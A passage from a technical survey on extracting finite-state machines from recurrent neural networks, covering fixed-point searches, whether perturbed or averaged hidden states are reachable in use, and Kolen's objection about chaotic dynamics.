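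The hardest language for the LSTMs required a 1 in the fifth position from the end. The rule is short, but a machine must remember the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. The extractor ran out of time with 28 states and 68% agreement.

The stopping rule limits the method's ability to detect rare behaviour. The search tries strings in order of length and stops if it goes more than five symbols beyond the length of the last counterexample without finding another, or after more than ten splits that produce no counterexample. For the network that resumes after fifteen 0s, the last counterexample was the string 11, so the search would stop after strings of seven symbols, but the shortest string that reveals the fault has seventeen.

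Extractors that choose all their strings in advance, such as that of Ginn and colleagues (2026), avoid the computation that repeated equivalence queries require, but the machines they produce will lack any state those strings don't reach.

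## Finding fixed points from perturbed hidden states

Re-extraction itself seems to be untested, but for more than a decade researchers have started trained networks from chosen hidden states for a related purpose. They look for fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant:

F(h*, x) = h*

A stable fixed point attracts nearby hidden states, so a network can use it to hold a memory. An unstable fixed point repels them in at least one direction. A saddle is an unstable point that also attracts in some directions, and hidden states from a large region can approach it and then move on to two different stable points. An ordinary run may slow down near a saddle but will almost never settle there, so a log of such runs contains little direct evidence of it.

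### Searching by minimisation

Running a network forwards finds its stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds those that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, as Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, point out. Their method minimises a function instead of running the network. In the notation used here, the function is

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

or half the squared distance that the hidden state moves in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The search has four steps:

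1. Record hidden states while the network performs its task, and draw a random sample of them as starting states.
2. Hold the input constant and let an optimiser adjust h from each starting state to reduce q. The weights do not change.
3. Keep the results where q is close to zero and remove duplicates.
4. Approximate the update near each fixed point by a linear one, and use it to judge stability.

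The optimiser can get stuck in local minima, so the search needs many starting states, and some researchers add noise to them. The sampling function in rnntoolkit's *fixed points* module can do this, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states, one based on the network's average activity and five that are slightly perturbed copies of it.

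For the fourth step, let δ be a small deviation from the fixed point. Then

F(h* + δ, x) ≈ h* + Jδ,

where the matrix J holds the derivative of each component of the new hidden state with respect to each component of the old one. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the deviation by the matching eigenvalue. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, and unstable if any has a magnitude above 1.

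The eigenvalues are easy to compute from the wrong matrix. Katz (2017), in *A Cognitive Robotic Imitation Learning System Based on Cause-Effect Reasoning*, reports that an earlier paper used the derivative of F(h) − h instead of F(h), which lowers each eigenvalue by 1. An eigenvalue of 1.5, which indicates instability, then appears as 0.5. Correcting the error changed the counts slightly but not the earlier paper's conclusions.

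### An example with one hidden unit

Consider a network with a single hidden unit and the update

F(h, x) = tanh(2h + x).

With x = 0, the network has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.958. The derivative at 0 is 2, so a small deviation doubles at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.958 the derivative is 0.17, so small deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size and both points are stable.

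From a start of 0.1, an ordinary run goes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854 on its way to 0.958. Minimising q from the same start moves h the other way, towards 0:

| Starting state | End of an ordinary run | End of the minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.958 | −0.958 |
| −0.1 | −0.958 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.958 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.958 | 0.958 |

With small downhill steps, the minimisation finds the unstable point from any start between about −0.44 and 0.44. Only the first three states of the run from 0.1 are in that range. A sample taken mostly from long, settled runs could therefore miss the unstable point, so it is better to include hidden states from when the network is moving from one stable point to another.

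The fixed points also depend on the input. At x = 0.55, the lower stable point and the unstable point have disappeared, and every run ends at the remaining fixed point, which is positive. But near h = −0.716 the hidden state still moves by less than 0.009 per step. A run that starts at −0.9 takes 25 steps to become positive, compared with three when x = 1. The function q has a local minimum at this slow point, so the search can return it even though it is not a fixed point.

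### The flip-flop memory

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each bit had its own input, which was usually 0 with occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. The matching output had to hold the sign of that input's latest pulse, regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore needed eight memories, one for each combination of signs.

They ran the network through all the transitions between memories and picked 600 hidden states at random from these runs. With the inputs held at zero, the minimisation found 26 distinct fixed points:

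| Unstable directions | Fixed points | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | One for each memory |
| 1 | 16 | Saddles between memories |
| 4 | 2 | No obvious use |

To check that the network used the saddles, they took one transition and varied the size of the pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the hidden state closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the other memory. This is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because it shows how the network responds to an actual input. There was no such evidence for the two points with four unstable directions. Runs started beside them seemed to connect three memories, but nothing indicated that the network needed these points for the task.

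Other researchers have repeated the flip-flop experiment with different designs. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is software that calculates the derivatives automatically, so users do not have to derive them for each kind of network. In the paper's example, an LSTM with only 16 units also had eight stable points, with saddles between them.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) comes closer to extracting a machine. It estimated the probability of moving from each fixed point to every other in its flip-flop networks, using 100 runs per fixed point. Stable points led nowhere else, and every unstable point led to at least two others. The graphs of these transitions were very similar across network designs. They resemble probabilistic finite-state machines, but their transitions show where the network drifts without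 input, whereas an extracted machine needs a transition for each input symbol.

### Slow points and the limits of linear models

A network can store information for a short time without a true fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of its last two input pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. The search found only two fixed points, but it also found a surface of slow points, where the hidden state drifted too slowly to matter during a normal trial of about 30 seconds.

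They then replaced the network with 2,000 linear models, one per slow point, and always used the model for the nearest point. This combined model was a usable summary of the network, though it was much better at storing a new value than at moving the previous one. After a new pulse, its mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous value into the place of the older one.

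*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that linear approximations are valid only near fixed points, not slow points, and that researchers choose the speed threshold subjectively. Thresholds vary widely. *JEDI* (2026) used 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and 10⁻⁹ for motor cortex recordings. In the one-unit example at x = 0.55, q is about 0.00004 at the slow point, so Sussillo and Barak's threshold for slow points, 0.0001, would include it, but either *JEDI* threshold would exclude it. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a more informative test, which requires the speed to be orders of magnitude lower than in the network's normal behaviour.

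Even near a true fixed point, a linear model soon fails if the hidden state moves away. At the unstable point of the one-unit network, the linear model predicts that a hidden state of 0.1 will become 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6, but the real network's hidden state never goes beyond 1. The model correctly predicts that the hidden state will leave the fixed point, but not where it will end up.

Short-term behaviour can also be hard to see from eigenvalues alone. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that repeatedly updates an internal state. All the eigenvalues at its fixed points had magnitudes below 1, yet some small deviations could grow before they shrank. Untrained versions were stable too, so the stability did not come from training. As the information reaching the update changed, the fixed point moved, and the state followed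 about one step behind. Fixed points calculated for constant input therefore described this network well, even though its input varied.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and Arroyo (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to language models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In many of these models, each layer in the loop settled at its own fixed point, so the state followed the same cycle on every pass.

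### Fixed points that local searches miss

Finding the same fixed points from hundreds of starting states does not prove that there are no others, and even a small network can have many. For example, ten unconnected copies of the one-unit network form a network with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed points, because each unit can rest at any of its three values.

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a more systematic search. They choose a direction c and look for all the hidden states that the update moves exactly along c or exactly opposite to it:

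F(h) − h = αc

The number α gives the size and sign of the movement. Under mild conditions, these hidden states form a curve called a directional fiber, and every fixed point lies on it because α is 0 where there is no movement. The program follows the curve in small steps. When α changes sign, the program has just passed a fixed point, and a local search finds the point's exact position. For a single unit, the curve is the whole line of possible values, and the change in h switches sign at −0.958, 0 and 0.958.

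The curve can have several separate pieces. The program starts from the all-zero hidden state, which is always on the curve for the networks studied, so it misses any fixed points on the other pieces.

Katz compared directional fibers with Sussillo and Barak's method on random, untrained networks of 2 to 1,024 units, giving both methods the same time on each network. In networks of up to 16 units, Sussillo and Barak's method found slightly more fixed points. In larger networks, directional fibers often found many more. In one 64-unit network, directional fibers found 694 fixed points that Sussillo and Barak's method missed, and missed 476 that it found. In the larger networks, the two methods usually had only the all-zero fixed point in common.

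Katz constructed each network to have as many known fixed points as it had units. Both methods found nearly all of these in two-unit networks but almost none in networks with 32 or more units, so their lists for the larger networks were far from complete. The program for directional fibers also reached its step limit there, so more time might have helped. Because the two methods' results overlapped little, combining the methods may help. Katz proposes starting that program from fixed points found by the local search, which would let it reach pieces of the curve it would otherwise miss. These results may not carry over to trained networks, which could have far fewer fixed points.

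For some networks, a program can find every fixed point. If each unit's response consists of straight-line segments, the space of hidden states divides into regions where the update is exactly linear. The program can solve for the fixed point of each region's linear update and check whether it lies in that region. Normally there are too many regions to check, but *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows that restricting the connections to a few patterns greatly reduces the number. Its search found all 17 fixed points of one such network, while an approximate method using the same amount of computation generally missed some.

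### Differences from re-extraction

Re-extraction and fixed-point search both start from recorded or perturbed hidden states, but re-extraction keeps the starting state and varies the input, while fixed-point search keeps the input and varies the state. The optimiser may move far from the macrostate where it started, and the minimisation does not require the final state to be reachable.

In the invented network, input a makes the hidden state alternate between C-odd and C-even. Neither contains a fixed point on a, so minimising q from C's recorded members would end somewhere else. To find the alternation, the tester would have to minimise the movement over two steps,

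½‖F(F(h, a), a) − h‖².

Even this would not correct C's entry for b or fill the gap for c. Re-extraction does both by taking single steps from the recorded members.

Each constant input also needs its own fixed-point search. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* calculates fixed points for 50 combinations of inputs, but a network that reads text would need a separate search for every word. The linear model can include a term for small changes in the input, but *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* omits this term for most of its analysis because the input is constant. The term would not help much with symbols, since changing the input from b to c is not a small change.

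Fixed points could still help a tester choose starting states for re-extraction. Saddles often lie on the boundary between hidden states that end at different stable points, so tests on both sides of a saddle could show whether a macrostate needs to be split. But saddles are only isolated points on the boundary. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) trains a second neural network to locate the rest of it, so a tester can calculate the smallest perturbation that would cross it. The boundary applies only to a fixed input. In the one-unit network, the starting states −0.1 and 0.1 lead to opposite stable points when x = 0, but to the same one when x = 0.55.

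## Whether tested states can occur in use

A tester can set a network's hidden state to any vector, including one that no input would produce. A mistake that occurs only when the network starts from such a vector will never affect a user. Recorded hidden states avoid this problem because inputs produced them, but noisy copies, averages and the results of a fixed-point search may not.

### Visited, reachable and settable states

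The hidden states of a network form three sets, each contained in the next. Visited states are those the network enters on strings from its domain, and a log records some of them. Reachable states are those that any input string, inside or outside the domain, can produce from the normal starting state. Settable states are all the vectors a tester can write into the network.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the differences. Its update is

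F(h, x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.5(h − 0.5) − x)).

The unit stores one bit as a value near 0.1 or near 0.9, and it starts at 0.1. A blank (x = 0) keeps the bit, a set pulse (x = 4) moves the value to 0.9, and a reset pulse (x = −4) moves it to 0.1. A nudge (x = 1) is too weak to change the bit. In the domain, a long run of blanks follows every pulse or nudge, so the unit always has time to settle.

| Set | Values of h |
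|---|---|
| Visited | Between 0 and 0.23, or between 0.86 and 1 |
| Reachable | The visited values and some in between, such as 0.38 and 0.59 |
| Settable | Any number, including 0.5 and 7 |

The extra reachable values come from nudges in quick succession. The first nudge takes the unit from 0.1 to 0.23, the second to 0.38 and the third to 0.59. If blanks follow the second nudge, the unit falls back to 0.1, but if they follow the third, it rises to 0.9. Three nudges in a row therefore switch the bit, and no string from the domain would show this. The value 7 is unreachable because every update gives a number between 0 and 1.

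Most values between 0 and 1 are unreachable too. With a finite alphabet, one could list all the input strings in order of length, and so all the reachable states, but a list covers almost none of a continuous range. Noise from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on a reachable state.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a related result for transformers. Steering adds a fixed vector to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. In tests on three small models, an algorithm recovered prompts from their unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original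 prompt.

Different prompts almost surely give a transformer different activations, but van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent parity network merged the hidden states of many strings, so one state can have many access strings. Mishra and colleagues also show that even if steering makes a transformer's activations match those from another prompt at one position, they almost surely differ at the next. In a recurrent network, a single match is enough, because identical hidden states stay identical when given the same later inputs.

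Re-extraction shouldn't require a set state to match a reachable one exactly. A noisy copy might differ from a reachable state only in the tenth decimal place, or only in ways that don't affect the network's outputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the second case. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, a change δ with Wδ = 0 has no effect on the result, even if the changed vector is unnatural. An unreachable starting state does no harm to an extracted machine if some reachable state in the same macrostate gives the same outputs on every continuation. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

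### Misleading averages

Suppose a coarse quantizer puts the one-unit network's two stored values, 0.1 and 0.9, in the same macrostate. The model vector is their average, 0.5, which the network never visits in its domain. The tester tries a nudge from each of the three values and then feeds the network blanks until it settles:

| Starting state | After one nudge | After the blanks |
|---|---|---|
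| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

A nudge leaves both stored values unchanged, but a tester who used only the average would conclude that it sets the bit to 0.9. The network would also seem to have a third stored value, because the average is an unstable fixed point and stays at exactly 0.5 when the inputs are all blanks. The quantizer assigns the average to the right macrostate, so checking that assignment would not catch either mistake.

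A map in Jacobsson's thesis shows how this could happen in a trained network. The network had two hidden units and predicted the next letter in the language made from ba, dii and guuu. It predicts u from hidden states in the upper half of the map, a from those at the lower left, and i from those at the lower right. In the centre, no output unit is active. The average of three hidden states, one from each vowel's region, could fall in the centre and yield no prediction, although each of the three yields a vowel.

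Networks that generate text have a similar problem. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) describes one recurrent network that turns a sentence into a vector and another that turns the vector back into a sentence. When the second network decoded points between the vectors of two real sentences, the results were generally ungrammatical.

An average can even belong to a different class from all of its members. Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

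u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit assigns a vector to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. There are two natural vectors in each class:

| Vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
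| Average of the two: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted towards A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The average of the two A vectors is in class B. The last row illustrates the paper's own concern by adding the average A vector minus the average B vector to a natural B vector. This changes the class to A as intended, but only because of u₃, which is zero for every natural vector. An experimenter who looked only at the class would think the shift had worked by the circuit's normal mechanism.

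Such effects can also stay hidden until later. In an extended version of the circuit, the shifted vector gives the expected class when a second input is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third class, which natural vectors would not give in that range. By the same reasoning, a tester who starts a recurrent network from an unnatural state may see nothing wrong until the second or third input symbol.

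A simple improvement is to replace the average with the recorded member closest to it, which is always reachable. If the members form two clumps, such as at 0.1 and 0.9, that member represents only one of them, so the tester needs at least one member from each.

### How much lies outside the domain

A reachable state may still be irrelevant to the network's normal work. Jacobsson and Ziemke (2003) compared breadth-first search with sampling and measured the gap between visited and reachable states. Their comparison does not cover states that only a tester could create, because breadth-first search only explores reachable states.

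Besides the six-letter language and the runs of 0s and 1s, the study used an exclusive-or task, in which every third bit is 1 if the two bits before it differ and 0 if they are the same.

Besides comparing regions, the researchers calculated what share of the search's test strings could occur in the domain. The share was very low for the six-letter networks, which also had the largest excess of regions, and for the networks trained on runs of 0s and 1s.

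Most possible strings cannot occur at the start of a sequence, which helps to explain the result. In the exclusive-or task, 16 of the 64 possible six-bit strings can occur there. In the six-letter language, only 15 of the 46,656 possible strings of six letters can. The search tries only some strings, but it chooses them without regard to the domain.

The tasks also differed in how the extracted machines changed as the researchers raised q, the number of intervals per hidden unit:

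| Task | Value of q at which the machine first agreed with the training data | Networks whose machine seemed to stabilise |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 3 to 10 | 84% |
| Six letters | 2 to 8 | 2% |
| Runs of 0s and 1s | 21 or more, and never for 15% of networks | 5% |

A machine counts as stable here if finer grids kept giving an equivalent machine. Jacobsson and Ziemke warn that the percentages are not fully certain, because a machine that seemed stable might have started growing again at a higher q.

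A small finite-state machine can describe the six-letter language completely, and the networks predicted it perfectly. Yet almost all the extracted machines kept changing, even though one that agreed with the training data had appeared by q = 8. In 1997, Blair and Pollack had suggested that endless growth of this kind might show that a network was not behaving like a finite-state machine. Jacobsson and Ziemke's results are evidence against using that test on prediction networks. Training evaluates a network only on strings from the domain, so its behaviour on other strings can be complicated without reducing its accuracy.

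### Which of these states matter

Re-extraction faces the same difficulty as breadth-first search. Jacobsson concedes that a program that chooses its own tests, like the proposed Empirical Machine, no longer has the domain to guide it, and that many of the resulting rules will be irrelevant to the network's actual work. The example in the thesis is a network whose only purpose is to predict equal runs of two symbols. Testing it with other strings would produce a large machine that mostly describes behaviour nobody needs to know about. Jacobsson concludes that active testing better suits systems without a tightly constrained domain.

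A state missing from the log may still belong to the domain, which weakens the objection. In Jacobsson and colleagues' log of simple English sentences, for example, the animal nouns had dead transitions at a point where the training language allows those nouns. Discarding everything outside the log would exclude them along with the words that the language does not allow at that point.

The domain can also change. If someone connects the one-unit network to a faulty sensor that repeats its signals, the network will receive rapid nudges. A switched bit is then reachable and may be serious, even though it would not appear in any log from the original sensor. The value of a test therefore depends partly on who or what supplies the inputs. The network's response to a string does not matter if the inputs come from a fixed program that cannot produce that string, but almost any string may eventually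 arrive if members of the public can type anything.

Labelling each transition in the machine by its source would accommodate both views. Users could then leave out transitions that need strings from outside the domain when they want a summary of normal behaviour, and include them when looking for rare failures. Transitions known only from hand-set states should be left out of both versions until someone finds an input that produces them.

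### Training from unfamiliar starting states

Research on long texts provides evidence that unfamiliar states arise in use and can cause failures. Modern recurrent language models can in principle read texts of any length, but many predict badly beyond the length of their training texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, explain this with their unexplored states hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model that trains on short texts and always starts from an all-zero state encounters only some of the states that long texts produce. With enough training, it adapts too closely to those states and fails when a longer text takes it to others.

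Their measurements fit this explanation. In a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba-2, a state-space model, the values in the hidden state were spread almost twice as widely after 8,192 tokens as after 2,048, the length of the training texts. The change came from only some parts of the state. Training on longer texts helped, but more training on short texts made the failure more likely.

If the hypothesis is right, starting the model from more varied states during training should help even if the texts remain short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried this on existing Mamba-2 models of three sizes. They gave each model 100 more training steps, about 0.02% of its original training, with one of four kinds of starting state:

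| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of equal strength everywhere | Slightly better on long texts | Still failed | Still failed |
| Noise fitted to the average and spread of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still failed |
| Final state of a different text | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens |
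| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens |

The models needed starting states that a text had actually produced, but they did not need to train on long texts, even in pieces, because the final states of other texts worked about as well as those from the same text. With 500 training steps, this method let models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens handle texts of 128,000. In a small model trained from scratch to copy strings of 50 to 100 symbols, it raised the share of characters copied correctly in 300-symbol strings from 27% to 47%.

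The model trained from other texts' final states had larger hidden states than the original at almost every position, but their spread stayed steady as the text got longer, so the size of the values alone was not the problem.

For re-extraction, the most useful comparison is between the two kinds of noise and the real final states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fitted an average and a variance to each part of the state but drew every number independently. They suspect this failed on the largest model because the values in its states depend more strongly on one another. Independent draws lose those dependencies, but the fitted noise described earlier for re-extraction keeps them because it combines the recorded members' deviations from their average. The experiment did not include that kind of noise, so it supports using recorded states as starting points but does not show that all fitted noise is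 unrealistic.

No single noise strength suited every model. In a smaller model, training from random noise did help with long texts, but too much noise made predictions worse and too little had no benefit.

Another observation is closer to what happens in re-extraction. The researchers used noisy starting states only in training and evaluated the models from the all-zero state. Adding noise at evaluation made predictions of the first few tokens significantly worse. A tester who started from a noisy state and fed the network only one or two symbols would be testing it when the noise does the most damage, and might mistake the effects of the noise for faults in the network.

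These experiments measured how well a model predicts text after training from altered states, and did not extract any finite-state machines. Re-extraction leaves the weights unchanged and tests whether the response from an altered state is typical of a macrostate. A kind of noise could be poor for training and still give the right transition, or the reverse. A direct test would compare transitions found from recorded, averaged and noisy states with those that fresh input strings produce in the same macrostates.

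### Confirming a finding with an access string

The best way to settle whether a finding can occur in use is to look for an input string that reproduces it from the normal starting state. Suppose a test started from hidden state h, fed the network the symbols u and observed some behaviour. The tester needs an access string w such that w followed by u produces the same behaviour. The hidden state after w does not have to equal h.

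For a recorded member of a macrostate, the log already contains w, so the tester can confirm the invented network's mistake on c without setting any hidden state. The tester still has to find out whether the strings that produce the mistake could occur in the domain.

If a tested state is a noisy copy or an average, the tester has to search for a string that leads to it. Some of these states can be ruled out without a search, such as one with a value of 7 in a unit that never exceeds 1, or an LSTM state whose two vectors have opposite signs in the same component. For the others, the tester can start with logged strings that end in the right macrostate, change a symbol or two, and keep the versions that bring the network closest to h. A machine learned with L* can also supply starting strings, because it has an access string for each of its states. The tester then appends u to the most promising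 strings and checks both the outputs and the final macrostate.

Trying every string is practical only for small alphabets and short strings. With three symbols, a program can run all strings of up to ten symbols in 88,572 steps if strings that begin the same way share their early steps. The news-title network has a vocabulary of 20,317 words, which gives more than 400 million two-word strings. Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that avoids trying every string by recovering a prompt one token at a time. But it needs the activations at every position, and a tester who has made up a single hidden state has no earlier states to work from.

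If the search finds a string, the machine can include the behaviour, with the string as evidence and a note on whether the domain allows it. A failed search leaves the finding unconfirmed, because a longer search might have succeeded. The three noisy copies of C that landed far from every model vector should therefore not get their own macrostate until the tester finds a string that leads to one of those places.

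The one-unit network shows why the tester should repeat the whole test after finding a string that ends near h. In tests started from the average, 0.5, a nudge appeared to set the bit to 0.9, and blanks appeared to leave the unit at 0.5 indefinitely. The string "nudge, blank, nudge, nudge" takes the unit from its normal starting state to 0.51. Another nudge followed by blanks then takes it to 0.9, confirming the first finding. But blanks alone also take it to 0.9, so the string does not reproduce the supposed third stored value. Even the confirmed finding requires nudges closer together than the domain allows, and it does not apply to a unit that has settled at 0.1, where a single nudge leaves the bit unchanged.

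## Whether nearby hidden states behave alike

A tester who adds noise to a recorded hidden state assumes that the noisy copy is in the same functional state, meaning that the network would give the same outputs from either one on every continuation. If it isn't, the test results apply to a different functional state. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the network does to small differences between hidden states.

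### How small differences grow or shrink

Two update rules for a single number between 0 and 1 show the extremes. One doubles the number and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. The other halves it. If two hidden states start 0.001 apart, the difference between them develops as follows:

| Steps | If each step doubles it | If each step halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
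| 5 | 0.032 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | About 1 | About 0.000001 |

After ten doublings the calculated difference is as large as the whole range, so the tester can no longer infer anything about one hidden state from the position of the other. Reducing the noise helps very little. Halving it delays this point by one step, and cutting it to a thousandth delays it by about ten.

Many networks shrink small differences between hidden states in some regions and enlarge them in others. In the one-unit memory described earlier, the slope of the update for a blank input is 0.495 near either stored value, so a blank roughly halves a small difference there. Near the unstable point at 0.5, the slope is 1.375, so a blank enlarges the difference by more than a third.

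Whether two hidden states behave alike depends on more than the distance between them. Two states a billionth apart give different outputs if an output boundary runs between them, and even a growing difference is harmless if no output ever depends on it.

### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued that sensitivity of this kind undermines the whole practice of extracting finite-state machines. The argument has four steps:

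1. Two hidden states are the same state of a machine only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input.
2. Extractors group hidden states by position instead.
3. In some networks, nearby hidden states move apart exponentially while staying within a bounded region.
4. However small the extractor makes its macrostates, the hidden states in one of them will therefore scatter over several others, whatever the input. The machine looks random although the network is deterministic.

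Kolen showed that nearby hidden states can come to behave differently, using a network with three hidden units and no varying input. The network outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. A thousand starting states, all within a ball of radius 0.01, gave the same output at first. At step seven, some gave A and others gave B. At step ten they all gave A again, so a tester who checked only that output would have missed the divergence. By step 17 their outputs differed again, and by step 50 the states had spread over the full range that the network visits.

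This claim is stronger than the earlier point that a coarse quantizer can make a network look random. A finer quantizer fixes that problem, but no quantizer is fine enough for Kolen's network. The weak point is the third step, which holds for only some networks. Kolen built the example by hand, so it does not show how often training produces such a network.

Kolen's other argument, developed with Jordan Pollack, is that the kind of machine a researcher finds depends on the regions the researcher chooses. In their example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is to the right (r) or left (l) of a line. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and the two lengths differ by at most one. Records from wheels of many speeds form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because a recogniser would have to count to any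 number. The language needs a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a language that needs a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

The example depends on pooling many wheels. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs when the observer uses one line, so the argument does not show that an extractor can turn one trained network into any kind of machine. A trained network's outputs also already divide its states in one way. But the extractor chooses all the finer divisions, and the warning applies to those. Kolen accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who wants only a finite-state machine and will discard the network. That exception does not cover re-extraction, because its purpose is to describe the network.

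### When a finite-state machine fits exactly

Mike Casey published a theorem in 1996 that answers Kolen for one class of networks. As Ginn and colleagues summarise it, a network that robustly learns a finite-state language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the states of the machine that recognises the language. Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995), an early version of their 1997 article, states that dividing the hidden-state space into equal intervals will recover the machine from such a network if the intervals are small enough.

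The important condition is "robustly", which roughly means that small errors in the hidden state do not disturb the computation. Suppose errors smaller than some size ε never change a later output. Two hidden states less than ε apart must then be in the same functional state, because an error that small could turn one into the other. If every region of a grid is narrower than ε, no region contains hidden states from different functional states, and a breadth-first search will build a correct machine.

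Re-extraction can safely use noise if and only if it is smaller than ε. In Kolen's network, no ε is small enough. For an ordinary trained network, the tester does not know in advance whether such an ε exists or how large it is.

Blair and Pollack devised a test for whether a network behaves like a finite-state machine. It starts with two regions, the hidden states that the network accepts and those that it rejects. It then splits any region in which an input symbol sends some hidden states to one region and some to another, and repeats this until no region needs splitting. Blair and Pollack prove that if the process stops with a deterministic machine, that machine matches the network exactly. The researcher does not choose the regions, which removes much of Kolen's worry about the observer.

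A computer can carry out the test only approximately, by rounding hidden states to the points of a grid. Because the grid is finite, the process always stops, so Blair and Pollack ran it on two grids and compared the results. If the network is a finite-state machine, the number of states should settle. Otherwise, it should keep growing as the grid gets finer. They trained networks with two hidden units on the original example strings for the seven Tomita languages:

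| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in the smallest machine for the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, when it had learned the examples | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, when it had learned the examples | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
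| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Networks 2, 3 and 7 still failed the test after 10,000 passes through the training data. For network 4, the machine extracted with the finer grid shrank from 2,564 states after pass 371 to four after pass 372, although the weights had moved by only 0.004. A tester therefore cannot tell from a network's weights, or from perfect training accuracy, whether the network has already gone through such a change.

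Judging hidden states by eye can be misleading. In network 5, they looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters, but the finer grid produced a machine of only seven states.

These networks learned from few strings, and Blair and Pollack suggest that fuller training sets might prevent the more complicated behaviour. They describe the test as strong evidence, not proof, and do not claim that it is efficient for larger networks. Besides chaos, growth can come from strings outside the domain, as in Jacobsson and Ziemke's six-letter networks. It can also occur because the network has learned to do something that no finite-state machine can do, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe in *Representation Beyond Finite States* for languages that require counting.

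### Settling for an approximate machine

Jacobsson takes a more practical view of networks that no finite-state machine fits, treating the extracted machine as a model that should mimic the network but be easier to understand. He lists the ability to handle chaotic systems among CrySSMEx's advantages. When a transition really does lead to several different states, the extracted machine gives a probability for each, and the user decides how much refinement is worthwhile.

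Under the doubling rule, refinement can require exponentially many macrostates. If the output is 0 when the hidden state is below one half and 1 otherwise, the next n outputs are the first n binary digits of the hidden state, so a machine that predicts all of them needs 2ⁿ macrostates. That is 1,024 for ten outputs and more than a million for twenty. The same arithmetic probably explains the exponential growth in Jacobsson's experiment with a chaotic equation.

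An approximate machine can still be useful if its users know how far ahead it is reliable. In a chaotic region, re-extraction might correctly establish only the next two or three outputs. A table entry that names a next macrostate implies that the machine is reliable for much longer, because the machine keeps predicting from there indefinitely.

### Do trained networks form clean clusters?

In the 2018 version of their study, Wang and colleagues tried to answer Kolen by experiment. For each of the seven Tomita languages, they trained ten networks that began every string from a different random hidden state. They extracted a machine from each network with every k from 3 to 15, making 130 attempts per language. The share of attempts that produced a fully accurate machine ranged from 50% to 100% and averaged 75%. They conclude that extraction is very insensitive to the starting conditions.

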